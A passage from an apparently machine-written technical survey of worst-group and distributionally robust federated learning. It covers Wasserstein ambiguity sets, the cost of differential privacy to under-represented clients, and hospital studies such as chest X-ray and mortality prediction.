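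For images, a radius can be misleading, because a ball that covers a harmless change of scanner can also cover a change that ought to alter the diagnosis. In a greyscale scan of 224 × 224 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, making every pixel 0.01 brighter moves the image by 2.24 in straight-line distance. Making a patch of 10 × 10 pixels 0.224 brighter moves it by the same amount. A radiologist would probably not notice the overall brightening but might take the patch for a nodule.

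### Training on the worst nearby records

Searching every distribution in a ball is impractical for a neural network. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replaced the fixed radius with a penalty c. For each record z, the computer looks for an altered record z′ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

loss on z′ − c × (distance from z to z′)²

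The model then trains on z′ instead of z. This resembles adversarial training, in which developers train an image classifier on deliberately perturbed images. Sinha and colleagues proved that, for smooth losses, a moderate level of protection requires little extra computing or data.

In the length-of-stay example, if the model predicts 5 days and a patient stayed 8, the loss is 4.5. With c = 2, the worst altered record is a stay of 9 days, and the penalised loss is 8 − 2 = 6. With c = 1, it is a stay of 11 days, and the penalised loss is 18 − 9 = 9. With c = ½ or less, there is no worst record, because the loss always grows faster than the penalty. Nguyen and colleagues therefore require c to be larger than a measure of how sharply the loss curves.

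Here the penalised loss is a fixed multiple of the ordinary loss, 4/3 for c = 2 and 2 for c = 1. A hospital with a smaller c therefore counts for more when the server searches for the worst mixture. If Hospitals A and B have c = 2 and Hospital C, with its 500 records, has c = 1, the worst-client solution moves from 5 days to 5.3 days, towards C.

### One ball for each client

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data*, combined these balls with the agnostic objective. They put a ball around each client's records and guard against every mixture of clients in which each client's distribution may lie anywhere in its own ball:

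minimise over w the maximum over λ of λ_1 F_1(w) + … + λ_K F_K(w)

F_i(w) is the highest expected loss within client i's ball. If every radius is zero, the objective is the same as Mohri and colleagues'. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) had already studied such a combination for pooled data in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*. They gave hospitals as an example of groups but ran their tests on financial data.

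Liu and colleagues proved that if every ball contains its client's true distribution, the set contains every mixture of the true distributions, so the model's expected loss on any such mixture can't exceed the worst-case loss that training minimised. If each of ten hospitals' balls has a 99% chance of containing the hospital's true distribution, all ten do with a probability of at least 90%. If each chance is 95%, that lower bound is only 60%. When the clients are very similar, one ball that contains all their distributions is enough, which can give a higher probability.

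The worst-case loss could still be far too pessimistic. Liu and colleagues show that it exceeds the true loss by at most L × (2r + D) when all the balls are large enough. Here L is how fast the loss can change as a record moves, r is the largest radius, and D is the largest distance between two clients. More records allow a smaller r but don't change D.

The theorem helps clients with few records but gives new clients no guarantee, because it assumes that the target population is a mixture of the clients that took part in training. A new hospital may still be inside the set. If Hospital A's records are 0.3 from its true distribution and the ball around them has a radius of 0.5, the ball contains any hospital within 0.2 of that true distribution. But nobody can tell whether a new hospital is that close until it has supplied some data. A new language would be far outside any sensible ball.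 Also, a small change to a word, unlike one to a pixel, usually doesn't produce another word.

The BiDRO-FedAvg algorithm runs the same rounds as DRFA, including the snapshot from a random local step, but adds a search for altered records in two places. In each local step, a client picks one of its records, searches for the worst altered version using its own penalty c_i, and trains on that version. When the server requests losses on the snapshot, each client picks a fresh record, searches for its worst altered version under the snapshot, and returns the penalised loss.

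For convex losses, the error after T local steps shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(3/8), apart from a term for imperfect searches. This matches DRFA's rate, but the proof allows only about T^(1/8) local steps per round. Running 10,000 steps would therefore take about 3,300 rounds, compared with 1,000 for DRFA. The coverage result also assumes balls of fixed radius, so it applies to the trained model only if the penalties imply large enough balls.

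In an earlier conference version, Liu, Li and colleagues' *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Multi-Source Data* (2026), every client takes one step per round and then contacts the server. The error there shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/√T. In a simulated regression with five clients, the method had a mean squared error of 0.0047, compared with 0.0057 for a version with one common penalty and 0.0132 for AFL. But the test population used the new method's own final mixture weights, which favours that method.

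### A test on market demand

The fuller test of BiDRO-FedAvg is also a simulation, and its task is to predict market demand, not medical outcomes. Six clients represent markets from emerging to "volatile late", with 600, 150, 100, 75, 50 and 25 training records. They train a linear model to predict demand, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the market's maturity, the price and the amount of advertising, although the true relation is not linear.

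After training, Liu and colleagues raised the volatile late market's share of the population from 2.5% to 60% and cut the emerging market's share from 60% to 2.5%. The inputs in five of the six markets also drifted by up to 0.045. The table gives the mean squared error on the new population, averaged over ten runs. With full participation, every client trained in each of 6,561 rounds. With matched rounds, every method ran for 2,187 rounds, and FedAvg, DRFA and BiDRO-FedAvg drew four clients per round, each of which took three local steps.

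| Method | Guards against | Full participation | Matched rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Neither change | 0.0352 | 0.0321 |
| AFL | A new mixture | 0.0148 | 0.0157 |
| DRFA | A new mixture | 0.0148 | 0.0146 |
| DRO-FL | A new mixture and drift, one penalty for all | 0.0142 | 0.0150 |
| BiDRO-FedAvg | A new mixture and drift, a penalty per client | 0.0136 | 0.0133 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from guarding against a new mixture. With full participation, this reduced the typical error (the square root of the figures in the table) from 0.188 to 0.122, and adding the balls reduced it further to 0.117. In the table's figures, the gap between DRFA and BiDRO-FedAvg is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.002 to 0.003. The runs were paired, so the gap could still be consistent across them, but Liu and colleagues report no test of this. BiDRO-FedAvg did about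 as well in 2,187 rounds as in 6,561, which is better evidence that it saves communication than the theory provides.

It is also unclear how much of the small gain comes from resisting drift. BiDRO-FedAvg had the lowest error at every level of drift, including none. For a linear model with squared error, altering the records again just multiplies the loss, provided the altered values stay within the allowed range. The volatile late market had the smallest penalty, which makes its losses count 9% to 23% more than the emerging market's. It also had 60% of the test population, so the extra weight would help whether or not its inputs drifted.

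When the mixture did not change, FedAvg had the lowest error. BiDRO-FedAvg had the lowest error only once the mixture had moved at least halfway to the new one, or five eighths of the way with matched rounds.

### How large to make the ball

The conference paper gives a formula for a radius that is large enough with a chosen probability. If a record has m values and m is more than a few, the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/N^(1/m), where N is the number of records. With ten values per record, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as many records. Hospital A has 16 times as many records as Hospital C, but C's radius would then be only 1.3 times A's. For images with thousands of pixels, more data would barely shrink the radius. Kuhn and colleagues warn that learning is hard with few records that each have many values.

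In practice, developers choose a penalty instead of a radius, and the radius that results from a given penalty varies with the model's error. In the length-of-stay example with c = 2, each altered stay moves by a third of that error. At a prediction of 5 days, the balls at A and C both have a radius of 1 day. At 7 days, A's is 1.67 and C's is 0.33. A hospital committee that wanted protection against a one-day shift therefore couldn't work out the right penalty in advance. Liu and colleagues list the six penalties they used but give no rule for choosing them for another network.

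Too large a radius makes the model ignore useful inputs. Suppose a lab value has a standard deviation of 1, each unit of it raises the outcome by 2, and other causes add random variation with a standard deviation of 2. A linear model trains against the worst distribution in a ball where only the lab value can move and distance is based on the average squared movement. The table shows the resulting slope and the typical error in three situations.

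| Training radius | Slope | No shift | Every value 0.5 higher | Worst shift of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.24 | 3.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.59 | 2.04 | 2.19 | 2.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 2.31 | 2.35 | 2.73 |
| 0.71 or more | 0 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

As expected, the model with a radius of 0.5 does best against the worst shift of size 0.5. But that shift raises the lab value of patients whose outcome the model already overestimates and lowers it for those whose outcome the model underestimates, which no analyser does. If a new analyser reads 0.5 too high for everyone, the model with a radius of 0.5 does worse than the unprotected one, and a radius of 0.2 is better than either. At a radius of 0.71, the model no longer uses the lab value.

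### Shifts that affect a whole device

A ball treats each record separately, but a camera or scanner usually distorts all its images in the same way. *Robust Federated Learning* (Reisizadeh, Farnia and colleagues, 2020) guards only against such shared distortions. It assumes that a device applies an affine shift, which turns each image x into Λx + δ. Here Λ is a matrix, not the set of mixtures, and can change contrast or blur the image, while δ can change its brightness. Each client looks for the Λ and δ that maximize its loss minus a penalty for their size, and trains the model on the distorted images. In the lab example, guarding only against a shared shift of up to 0.5 in either direction gives a slope of 1.6. The typical error is then 2.04 with no shift and 2.19 when every value is 0.5 higher, so the protection adds little error when there is no shift but also removes little when there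 is one.

Reisizadeh and colleagues' algorithm, FedRobust, updates Λ and δ a little at each training step and keeps them on the client, so it suits hospitals better than phones that train only once. The full matrix Λ is also large for a phone to store, with 9.4 million entries for a 32 × 32 colour photo. FedRobust gives every client equal weight and does not search for the worst mixture of clients.

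FedRobust was tested on CIFAR-10 photos, divided among ten clients with 5,000 photos each. Under affine shifts, its accuracy was up to 54% better than FedAvg's, and it generally beat training on images that had each been perturbed separately. The test shifts were the worst cases of the kind of shift that FedRobust trains against, so the result is little evidence of how it would do on photos from a real second camera. The penalty was chosen so that the distortions in training came to about 10% of the images' average squared size, and that figure wasn't based on comparing cameras either.

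Nguyen and colleagues' method, WAFL, is simpler than using one ball per client. It puts a single ball around the weighted average of the clients' data, and clients run FedAvg on altered records. The ball can be made large enough to contain every mixture of clients, but it then also contains many other populations. If we ignore the variation within each hospital, the average of the three hospitals is 5.55 days away from a population made up only of Hospital C's patients. A ball with that radius also contains a population in which a tenth of all patients stay 55 days longer. With one ball per client, the set contains the C-only population even if every radius is half a day.

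WAFL has an advantage when a new client can supply some data. The developers can then choose the weights that bring the average as close as possible to the new client and centre a smaller ball on that average. Nguyen and colleagues report that the method generalised to unseen domains, but their tests used benchmark datasets.

### Evidence from unseen hospitals

No published study appears to have trained a model with Wasserstein balls and tested it on a real hospital that took no part in the training. The evidence comes from simulations, financial data, photos and benchmarks. The case for using this method in medicine therefore rests on the mathematics, which supports it better for clients with little data than for new clients.

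A network could run the missing test on its own data by leaving out one hospital at a time, training three models on the rest (FedAvg, the worst mixture alone, and the worst mixture plus balls), and comparing them at the hospital it left out. For a fair comparison, it would have to choose the penalties without using that hospital, for example by leaving out a second one during tuning. The test would also need more computing. In the conference paper's simulation, the search took 30 steps for every training step, and on a neural network each search step takes roughly as much computing as a training step. Ten hospitals would give only ten comparisons, enough to detect a large benefit but probably not one like the 8% that the balls added in the market-demand simulation.

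## What privacy protection costs the worst-off clients

Worst-group training has to find the clients with high losses and give them more weight. Secure aggregation hides individual clients' updates from the server, and differential privacy limits how much any one client can change the model. Developers can combine these protections with worst-group training, but doing so lowers accuracy, usually most for clients with unusual data.

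### Finding high losses that the server can't see

AgnosticFedAvg needs only the total loss and the number of examples for each group, which secure aggregation can supply, but adding differential privacy makes small groups hard to measure. Suppose each phone caps the loss it reports at 10, and each group's total includes noise with a standard deviation of 10. The noise in the average loss then has a standard deviation of 0.05 for a group with 200 phones in the round and 2 for a group with 5. If a typical loss is 4, the server could easily mistake a well-served small group for the worst one, or overlook the group that really is the worst.

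Δ-FL does not use named groups. It trains on the fraction θ of clients with the highest losses, so the server needs the loss value at which that fraction begins. Pillutla and colleagues estimate this cut-off without showing the server any client's loss. Here is an example round with 100 phones, θ = 0.5, and losses between 0 and 8 that fall into eight bins of width 1.

1. The server sends out the model, and each phone measures its own loss.
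2. Each phone fills in 14 counts: one for each of the eight bins, one for each of the four neighbouring pairs of bins, and one for each half of the range. A phone with a loss of 2.6 enters a 1 for the bin from 2 to 3, the pair from 2 to 4 and the half from 0 to 4. Its other counts are 0.
3. Each phone adds a little random noise to all its counts. Secure aggregation then gives the server only the noisy totals.
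4. The server looks for the bin edge that has as close as possible to half of the phones below it. If the totals show about 38 phones below 2, 52 below 3 and 71 below 4, the cut-off is 3.
5. Phones with a loss of 3 or more count in the average of the updates, and the others enter theirs with a weight of zero. Secure aggregation hides which phones did which.

Grouping bins into pairs and halves lets the server add up fewer noisy totals. To count the phones below 7, it adds three totals (0 to 4, 4 to 6 and 6 to 7) instead of seven. But each phone now appears in three totals instead of one, so each total needs more noise. With eight bins, the two effects roughly cancel. With 1,024 bins, the worst-case noise is about a third of what it is with single bins alone.

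Pillutla and colleagues tested the estimate on 256 random losses with 64 bins. At ε ≈ 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the cut-off missed by 14 percentage points on average, so a search for the median might return the 36th or the 64th percentile. At ε ≈ 5, the error was 3 points. A 14-point error matters more when θ is small, since a developer who wanted the worst 10% of clients could get the worst 24%, or none at all. At a given ε, ten times as many phones cut the error caused by the noise to about a tenth. These values of ε cover a single estimate, and a client's privacy loss grows with every round it joins.

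Another experiment tested the training of whole models under differential privacy, using synthetic data. The 2,500 training clients each had an uneven mix of ten classes, while almost all of each test client's examples came from a single class. Training ran for 1,000 rounds of 100 clients each, and the privacy budget covered both the cut-offs and the model updates. At ε = 5, the 90th percentile of the error across test clients was 55.7% for FedAvg and 52.6% for Δ-FL with θ = 0.5, with no clear difference in the mean error. With θ = 0.25, the 90th percentile was about 51.4%, but the mean error was 0.6 points higher.

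Δ-FL's advantage shrank as privacy became stricter. When ε fell from 10 to 3, the 90th-percentile error rose by 1.6 points for Δ-FL with θ = 0.5 and by 0.2 points for FedAvg, though Δ-FL still had the lower error at ε = 3. This is good evidence that private worst-group training can work, but it comes from one artificial task with a loose δ of 1/2,500. Pillutla and colleagues were unsure whether AFL, the q-fair method or tilted loss could work with differential privacy at all.

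### Why clipping and noise hurt unusual clients

Clipping shrinks large updates, and clients that the model fits badly tend to return large ones. Suppose a model with one parameter already minimizes the average loss over 100 phones. Ninety-five phones return an update of −0.1 and five phones with unusual data return +1.9, so the updates add to zero and the model stays where it is. If the server clips updates at 0.5, they add to −7, and the model moves away from the five phones. It stops when the other 95 phones' updates have shrunk to about −0.026 each. Clipping alone, before the server adds any noise, leaves the five phones with a worse model than ordinary averaging would.

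After clipping, noise hides what is left of a small group's signal. Every parameter gets the same amount of noise, whether 95 phones or five send updates that change it. If only five phones ever type a certain dialect word, the parameters for that word get five clipped updates and as much noise as the parameters for the most common words.

*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) gave the first clear evidence that private training reduces accuracy most for underrepresented groups. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to recognise handwritten digits and cut the number of training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500. Without privacy, the model recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. With ε = 6.2, it recognised 98% of the 2s but only 77% of the 8s. Clipping alone and noise alone each left accuracy on the 8s at 93%, so most of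 the damage came from combining them. A random batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. Clipping and noise kept the model from learning them properly, so their gradients stayed large throughout training.

Training for longer did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but raised ε. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov saw similar losses for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English. Each group made up less than 2% of the training data in its test.

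"Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy" includes one federated test, a next-word model trained on posts by 80,000 Reddit users. The private and ordinary models were about equally accurate overall, but the private one did worse for people with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words. It did much better for people with very small vocabularies, who mostly posted emojis and symbols that the researchers had replaced with a single token. The test added little noise, and its ε was above the limit of 10 that the researchers aimed for in other experiments, so it is weak evidence of how strong privacy would affect a keyboard.

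In one test in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), private training reduced accuracy by 7 points on well-represented classes and by 68 on the under-represented one. On two tabular datasets, however, the minority group did not always lose more. The paper suggests that the loss depends on the complexity of a group's data as well as the group's size.

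The gap may also arise because developers usually reuse settings such as the learning rate from non-private training. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested whether tuning these settings for private training removes the gap, trying up to 384 combinations per dataset on tabular records and images. Tuning often improved the trade-off between accuracy and fairness but didn't reliably remove the gap, and tuning on private data leaks some private information. The result also depended on the measure. On US census records, differential privacy widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in ROC-AUC.

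Unusual clients may get weaker privacy as well as lower accuracy. The standard ε limits the privacy loss for every record, but a record with small gradients can have a lower limit. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) calculated an ε for each record and found that groups with lower accuracy generally had weaker privacy. In a dataset of small photos, the average ε for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, was 44% higher than for cars, the class with the highest.

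### What happens to patients

*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found only five that examined fairness between patient groups, with mixed results. Methods that reweight groups during training were almost entirely absent, so there is next to no medical evidence on combining differential privacy with worst-group training.

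One of those five fairness studies, *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues, 2024), trained a model on 153,502 chest X-rays from a German hospital to detect eight findings, such as pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. The table gives ROC-AUC in percent, averaged over the findings.

| Patients' age | Training images | No privacy | ε = 7.9 | ε = 0.29 |
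|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 4,279 | 91.6 | 89.7 | 86.5 |
| 30 to 59 | 42,340 | 91.0 | 89.0 | 85.2 |
| 60 to 69 | 36,882 | 89.7 | 87.3 | 83.0 |
| 70 to 79 | 48,864 | 88.7 | 86.3 | 81.7 |
| 80 or over | 21,137 | 88.2 | 85.5 | 81.3 |

The model performed best on the smallest group, the youngest patients, at every level of privacy. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues think this is because young patients' X-rays are cleaner and easier to read. Based on differences in accuracy between groups, they conclude that privacy largely did not worsen discrimination by age or sex. Their ROC-AUC figures are slightly less reassuring, since the gap between the youngest and oldest patients grew from 3.5 points without privacy to 4.2 at ε = 7.9 and 5.2 at ε = 0.29.

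At ε = 7.9, private training generally reduced performance most on the findings that the non-private model detected least well. Performance fell by 3.8 points on congestion and 1.6 points on fluid around the right lung. The size of the loss had almost no correlation with the number of examples of a finding. This is a problem for worst-group training, which gives more weight to the cases that private training damages most.

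Strict privacy settings reduce performance more on smaller datasets. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also trained a model to detect pancreatic cancer on 975 CT scans. At ε = 8 it was not significantly worse than the non-private model, but at ε of about 1 or less, it performed noticeably worse for patients in some age groups. Both tests used pooled data from one hospital. The privacy guarantee for the X-rays covers a single image, but patients averaged about four images each, so their protection is weaker than the ε values suggest.

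### Extra weight needs extra noise

The tests above weighted every client or record equally. Worst-group training weights them unequally, so the same privacy guarantee reduces accuracy more.

In a round with 1,000 phones, equal weights and a clipping bound of 1, each phone has a weight of 0.001 and can change the weighted average by at most 0.001. If the server instead gives 50 badly served phones half of the total weight, each of them has a weight of 0.01 and can change the average by up to 0.01. The noise has to hide the phone with the most influence, and it must grow in proportion to that influence. The same privacy guarantee therefore needs ten times as much noise, which also affects the other 950 phones.

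The superquantile makes the relationship easy to see, since it caps each weight at 1/(θn) for n phones.

| θ | Largest weight among 1,000 phones | Noise compared with equal weights | Phones needed to bring the noise back down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1× | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 2× | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10× | 10,000 |

In the synthetic test, stricter privacy hurt Δ-FL more than FedAvg, probably because the same noise was divided among half as many updates. With θ = 0.5, about 50 of the 100 clients in a round contributed to Δ-FL's average.

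If the server kept the original noise, the phones with ten times the weight would lose privacy instead. If σ, the noise relative to the largest possible contribution, falls from 10 to 1, each round adds 0.5 to a phone's privacy loss ρ rather than 0.005. Clipping each update after weighting it doesn't help either. A bound of 0.001 on the weighted updates would keep the noise low, but it could shrink the 50 phones' contributions back to what they were with equal weights. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov warned in 2019 that the usual limit on each record's influence no longer holds if training overweights or oversamples some records.

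Training the badly served phones more often weakens their privacy less than giving them more weight. If the server drew 500 of its 1,000 phones from the badly served group and weighted all of them equally, a phone in that group would take part ten times as often, so its ρ would be 10 times as high, compared with 100 times under weighting. Restoring the original guarantee would take about 3.2 times the noise instead of 10 times. But the server would have to know which phones belong to the group, and enough of them would have to be online.

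The arithmetic is similar for hospitals, which usually protect individual records. With FedAvg's weights, each of the 10,000 records in the three-hospital example has weight 0.0001. In the worst-client solution, Hospital C has half of the total weight and only 500 records, so each of its records has weight 0.001. Protecting C's patients as well as under FedAvg takes ten times the noise, and larger cohorts can't help here because C has no more patients to add.

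Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel (2026) avoid part of this problem in *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* by keeping client weights equal and fixed. Their method puts a Wasserstein ball around each client's records to guard against altered inputs and wrong labels, and adds noise to what each client sends. The noise a client needs is inversely proportional to its number of records, so a client with 500 records needs 16 times as much as one with 8,000.

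The experiments used five small public datasets, each split among four clients, with a total ε of about 3.7 and a tenth of the training labels flipped. The measure was macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and counts every class equally. The method scored highest among the private methods on three datasets, but most of its leads were smaller than the variation between runs. On records of skin diseases it scored 0.51, compared with 0.60 for ordinary private training and 0.92 for the same kind of method without privacy. When each client has only a few dozen records, protecting every record reduces accuracy by far more than a robust objective can recover.

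Developers can reduce this harm to the worst-off clients in a few ways. Recruiting more phones per round is the most dependable, though it uses up the available phones faster. Starting from a model trained on public data also helps, because the model then has less to learn from the private data. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues first trained their X-ray model on 210,652 public images, and this seemed to help under-represented patients most.

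Changing how the server clips can remove the bias in the 100-phone example. If the server multiplied every update by 0.26 instead of clipping only the large ones, the five phones would return +0.5, the other 95 would return about −0.026, and the sum would again be zero. But most updates would then be much smaller than the noise. Demelius and colleagues tested a similar method, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, and concluded that it may not be dependable because its results varied with the training settings. A weaker fairness setting, such as θ = 0.5 instead of 0.1, would limit the noise more simply, and Δ-FL's results without privacy were also better at 0.5.

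### High losses with other causes

A client can have a high loss because its patients are hard to predict or because training has given them too little weight. The loss can also be high because the client's labels are wrong, a sensor is broken or an attacker controls the device. Worst-group training gives all of these clients more weight. In ordinary machine learning, a developer could look at the data to find the cause, but in federated learning no one outside the client can.

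A cap on the weights limits how much one bad client can do, but a group of them can still gain a lot of influence. If 50 of 1,000 phones are hostile, they have 5% of the total weight when all phones are weighted equally. If all 50 are among the phones that count, they have half the weight at θ = 0.1, where only 100 phones count, and 10% at θ = 0.5, where 500 do. In Δ-FL, each phone compares its own loss with the cut-off, so a hostile phone could act as if its loss were high. Clipping limits the size of its update, but with secure aggregation, the server can't check that a phone running altered software clipped its update unless the protocol includes extra checks.

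Noisy data can do similar damage without an attack. In *DRFLM*, Wu, Liang and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict properties of molecules, which laboratories measure with some error. DRFA did worse than FedAvg, on average and for the worst client. Wu and colleagues attributed this mainly to noise within the clients' data, because the noisiest client tended to dominate the worst mixture.

The paper also gives an example of how this happens. Two clients have the same kind of data, but client 2 has wrong labels for 80% of the records in a narrow strip next to the boundary between the two classes. If the clients count equally, 40% of the labels in the strip are wrong, so the best model still classifies the whole strip correctly. That model makes no errors on client 1 but has a high loss on client 2 because of the wrong labels. Training for the worst client moves the boundary until the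 two losses are equal, at which point the model gets half of the strip wrong. More data from both clients would not correct this.

Wu and colleagues use mixup, in which each client trains on blends of its own records. For example, a patient with a blood value of 10 and outcome 0 and a patient with a value of 14 and outcome 1 can be blended, three parts to one, into a value of 11 with outcome 0.25. Blending therefore dilutes any single wrong label. Wu and colleagues prove that mixup restores the correct model in their example, and they report that it reduced the effect of noise in drug-discovery tasks. They chose it over dropping the records with the highest losses, which can discard some of the most useful ones. But mixup can only dilute scattered errors. If a hospital applies the wrong diagnostic cut-off to everyone, blending two of its records produces another with the same mistake.

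*Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) changes the ambiguity set instead. A Wasserstein ball around data with a few extreme outliers has to be very large to contain the true distribution, because the outliers have to move so far. The paper's distance allows records to be down-weighted as well as moved, with a penalty that doesn't depend on how far away they are, so a much smaller ball can contain the distribution without the outliers.

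The smaller ball still contains distributions with outliers, so the developers also supply a function h that gives each record a suspicion score. Training subtracts h from the record's loss, adjusts for any alteration to the record, divides by a constant, and weights the record by e raised to the result. With a constant of 1 and no alterations, a faulty record with a loss of 5 would count about 55 times as much as a normal record with a loss of 1 if h scored both records 0. If h scored the faulty record 6 instead, it would count about a seventh as much as the normal one. The training rule therefore relies on h for protection, and an outlier that h misses gets more influence than it would in ordinary training.

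Wang and colleagues suggest basing h on expert knowledge, such as limits outside which a blood value is physically implausible, which is sensible for catching broken sensors. Their other example, a model meant for young people in which h could treat older patients with different physiology as outliers, is riskier. They acknowledge that one client's outliers may be another client's valuable rare cases. A hospital network that wrote h without consulting its geriatric wards could remove the patients whom worst-group training was supposed to protect.

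Their method works on records and doesn't defend against a hostile client. A client that may send anything at all is called Byzantine, and the usual defences replace the average with something that ignores extreme updates, such as the median. In the first round of the length-of-stay example, the three hospitals' updates were −1.50, −0.75 and +3.00. The median is −0.75, and it would be the same if Hospital C had sent +300. The server can't tell a hospital with long-stay patients from an attacker trying to raise the predictions.

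Better statistical methods can't fully remove this problem. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) notes that Byzantine robustness is impossible without a limit on how much honest clients differ. Worst-group training is most useful when clients differ a lot, which is when Byzantine-robust defences work least well. Many of these defences also require access to each client's update, which secure aggregation prevents.

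A hospital with a high loss can investigate the cause by training a model on its own records and comparing it with the shared model. If the local model does much better, the records contain a pattern that the shared model has missed, and giving the hospital more weight would probably help. If the local model does just as badly, the labels may be noisy or the outcome hard to predict, and more weight would mostly harm the other hospitals. The comparison can't detect a consistent labelling error, because a local model can learn a wrong rule as easily as a right one, so someone at the hospital still has to read a sample of the records. That is feasible for ten hospitals with staff who know the patients, but not for a million phones, so on phones it is safer to cap the weights and use large groups than to try to identify the worst-off individuals.

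## What hospital studies show

Few medical studies compare worst-group training with ordinary training, and the largest of them found almost no benefit. That study used pooled records, so client drift, privacy noise and absent clients can't explain the result.

### Patient groups in pooled records

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, built models for five prediction tasks. Three used the records of 212,140 patients at Stanford's hospitals to predict, at admission, death in hospital, a stay of seven days or longer, and readmission within 30 days. The other two predicted deaths in intensive care, for 21,139 patients at one Boston hospital and 30,680 patients across the United States. They defined the groups to protect by age band, sex, or race and ethnicity.

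They compared ordinary training on everybody's records with four alternatives:

- training a separate model for each group
- drawing training batches with equal numbers of patients from every group
- choosing the settings and the stopping point by the worst group's score instead of the average
- worst-group training

The last came in five versions, each of which used a different measure of group performance: the group's loss, its loss with either of two adjustments for group size, its loss minus the part due to how common the outcome is, or its ROC-AUC.

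The alternatives rarely beat ordinary training overall, for the worst-off group or for any single group, though there was room to improve. In predicting deaths at Stanford, the ordinary model had a ROC-AUC of 0.85 for women and 0.78 for men, and of 0.89 for patients aged 30 to 45 but 0.73 for those over 75. The table lists the main cases where an alternative did better on that task.

| Approach | Who gained | Change |
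|---|---|---|
| Worst-group training by age | Ages 75 to 90 | Calibration error down 0.0037 |
| Equal batches | Black patients | Calibration error down 0.0035 |
| Separate models | Ages 18 to 30, and 30 to 45 | Calibration error down 0.0030 and 0.0027 |
| Settings chosen by worst ROC-AUC | Women, and patients of "other" race or ethnicity | ROC-AUC up 0.007 and 0.013 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between the model's predicted risk and the rate at which the outcome occurs. The gap roughly halved for Black patients and for the oldest and youngest patients, but it had been less than 0.7 percentage points to begin with. The study made hundreds of comparisons, so a few of its 95% intervals would have excluded zero by chance.

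Worst-group training by age raised the loss and lowered ROC-AUC, mostly for younger patients. Differences in unavoidable loss between age groups probably explain part of this. Only 0.7% of the youngest patients died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of the oldest. A model that predicted each group's death rate for every patient in it would have a loss of 0.04 on the youngest and 0.17 on the oldest, so raw loss makes the oldest group look worst however well the model predicts for it. The version of worst-group training that subtracted this baseline loss did the least harm.

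Pfohl and colleagues put worst-group training at a slight disadvantage by reusing the learning rate and network size that had suited ordinary training. They also warn that their large datasets and flexible models may hide benefits that would appear with smaller cohorts, simpler models or extreme imbalance. A network that includes a hospital with 500 records has extreme imbalance, so their result leaves open whether worst-group training helps in federated learning.

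They advise collecting more data on the groups that a model serves badly, or measuring something new that makes those groups' outcomes easier to predict. They mention decentralised training as one way to get more patients. On this view, federated learning helps a small group mainly by bringing in more of its records, and changing the weight of those records adds little.

The chest X-ray and photo tests by Alloula and colleagues are a partial exception. Reweighting helped there, but only when the groups were defined by the shortcut that caused the gap. Hospitals usually have data on age, sex and ethnicity, the groups that Pfohl and colleagues used.

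### Worst-group methods across separate sites

In *MedFL-Stress*, Naseer and Butt (2026) tested federated methods on a model that outlines brain tumours. They divided a public set of MRI scans among four simulated hospitals and left one hospital's scans unchanged. To imitate different scanners, they altered the contrast of the other hospitals' scans, rescaled and shifted their brightness, or added noise and blur. They measured performance with the Dice score, which is 1 when the model's outline matches the expert's exactly and 0 when the two don't overlap.

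FedAvg's average score was 0.8159, close to the 0.8323 of a model trained on the pooled scans, but its scores at the best and worst hospitals differed by 0.0850. Part of such a gap probably isn't caused by federated learning, since a noisy, blurred scan is harder to outline however the model is trained, and reweighting can't restore the missing detail.

Naseer and Butt report that FedBN narrowed FedAvg's gap between the best and worst hospitals by 41%, from 0.0850 to 0.0503, and raised the worst hospital's score from 0.7309 to 0.7656. These figures need checking because the best hospital scored 0.8159 under both methods, which is also FedAvg's reported average. An average can't equal the best score when another hospital scored 0.7309, unless the two come from different test scans. Naseer and Butt included no hospital that trained alone and no worst-group method, so their study measures the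 gap but doesn't test whether reweighting would close it.

*Pursuing Overall Welfare in Federated Learning through Sequential Decision Making* (2024) reports the fullest test of worst-group methods on naturally divided medical data. It used skin lesion photographs, which the dataset already divides among six clients, and clinical text from 11 clients. The skin scores are top-five accuracy, the share of photographs whose true diagnosis is among the model's five most likely. The text scores are ROC-AUC times 100. The table gives means over three runs, with standard deviations for the worst client.

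| Method | Skin, average | Skin, worst client | Text, average | Text, worst client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 87.4 | 69.9 ± 6.8 | 56.1 | 41.0 ± 4.3 |
| AFL | 87.4 | 68.2 ± 10.1 | 56.0 | 41.3 ± 3.9 |
| q-fair | 41.6 | 20.4 ± 23.2 | 56.9 | 40.2 ± 3.1 |
| Tilted loss | 87.9 | 77.3 ± 5.8 | 56.5 | 40.7 ± 4.4 |
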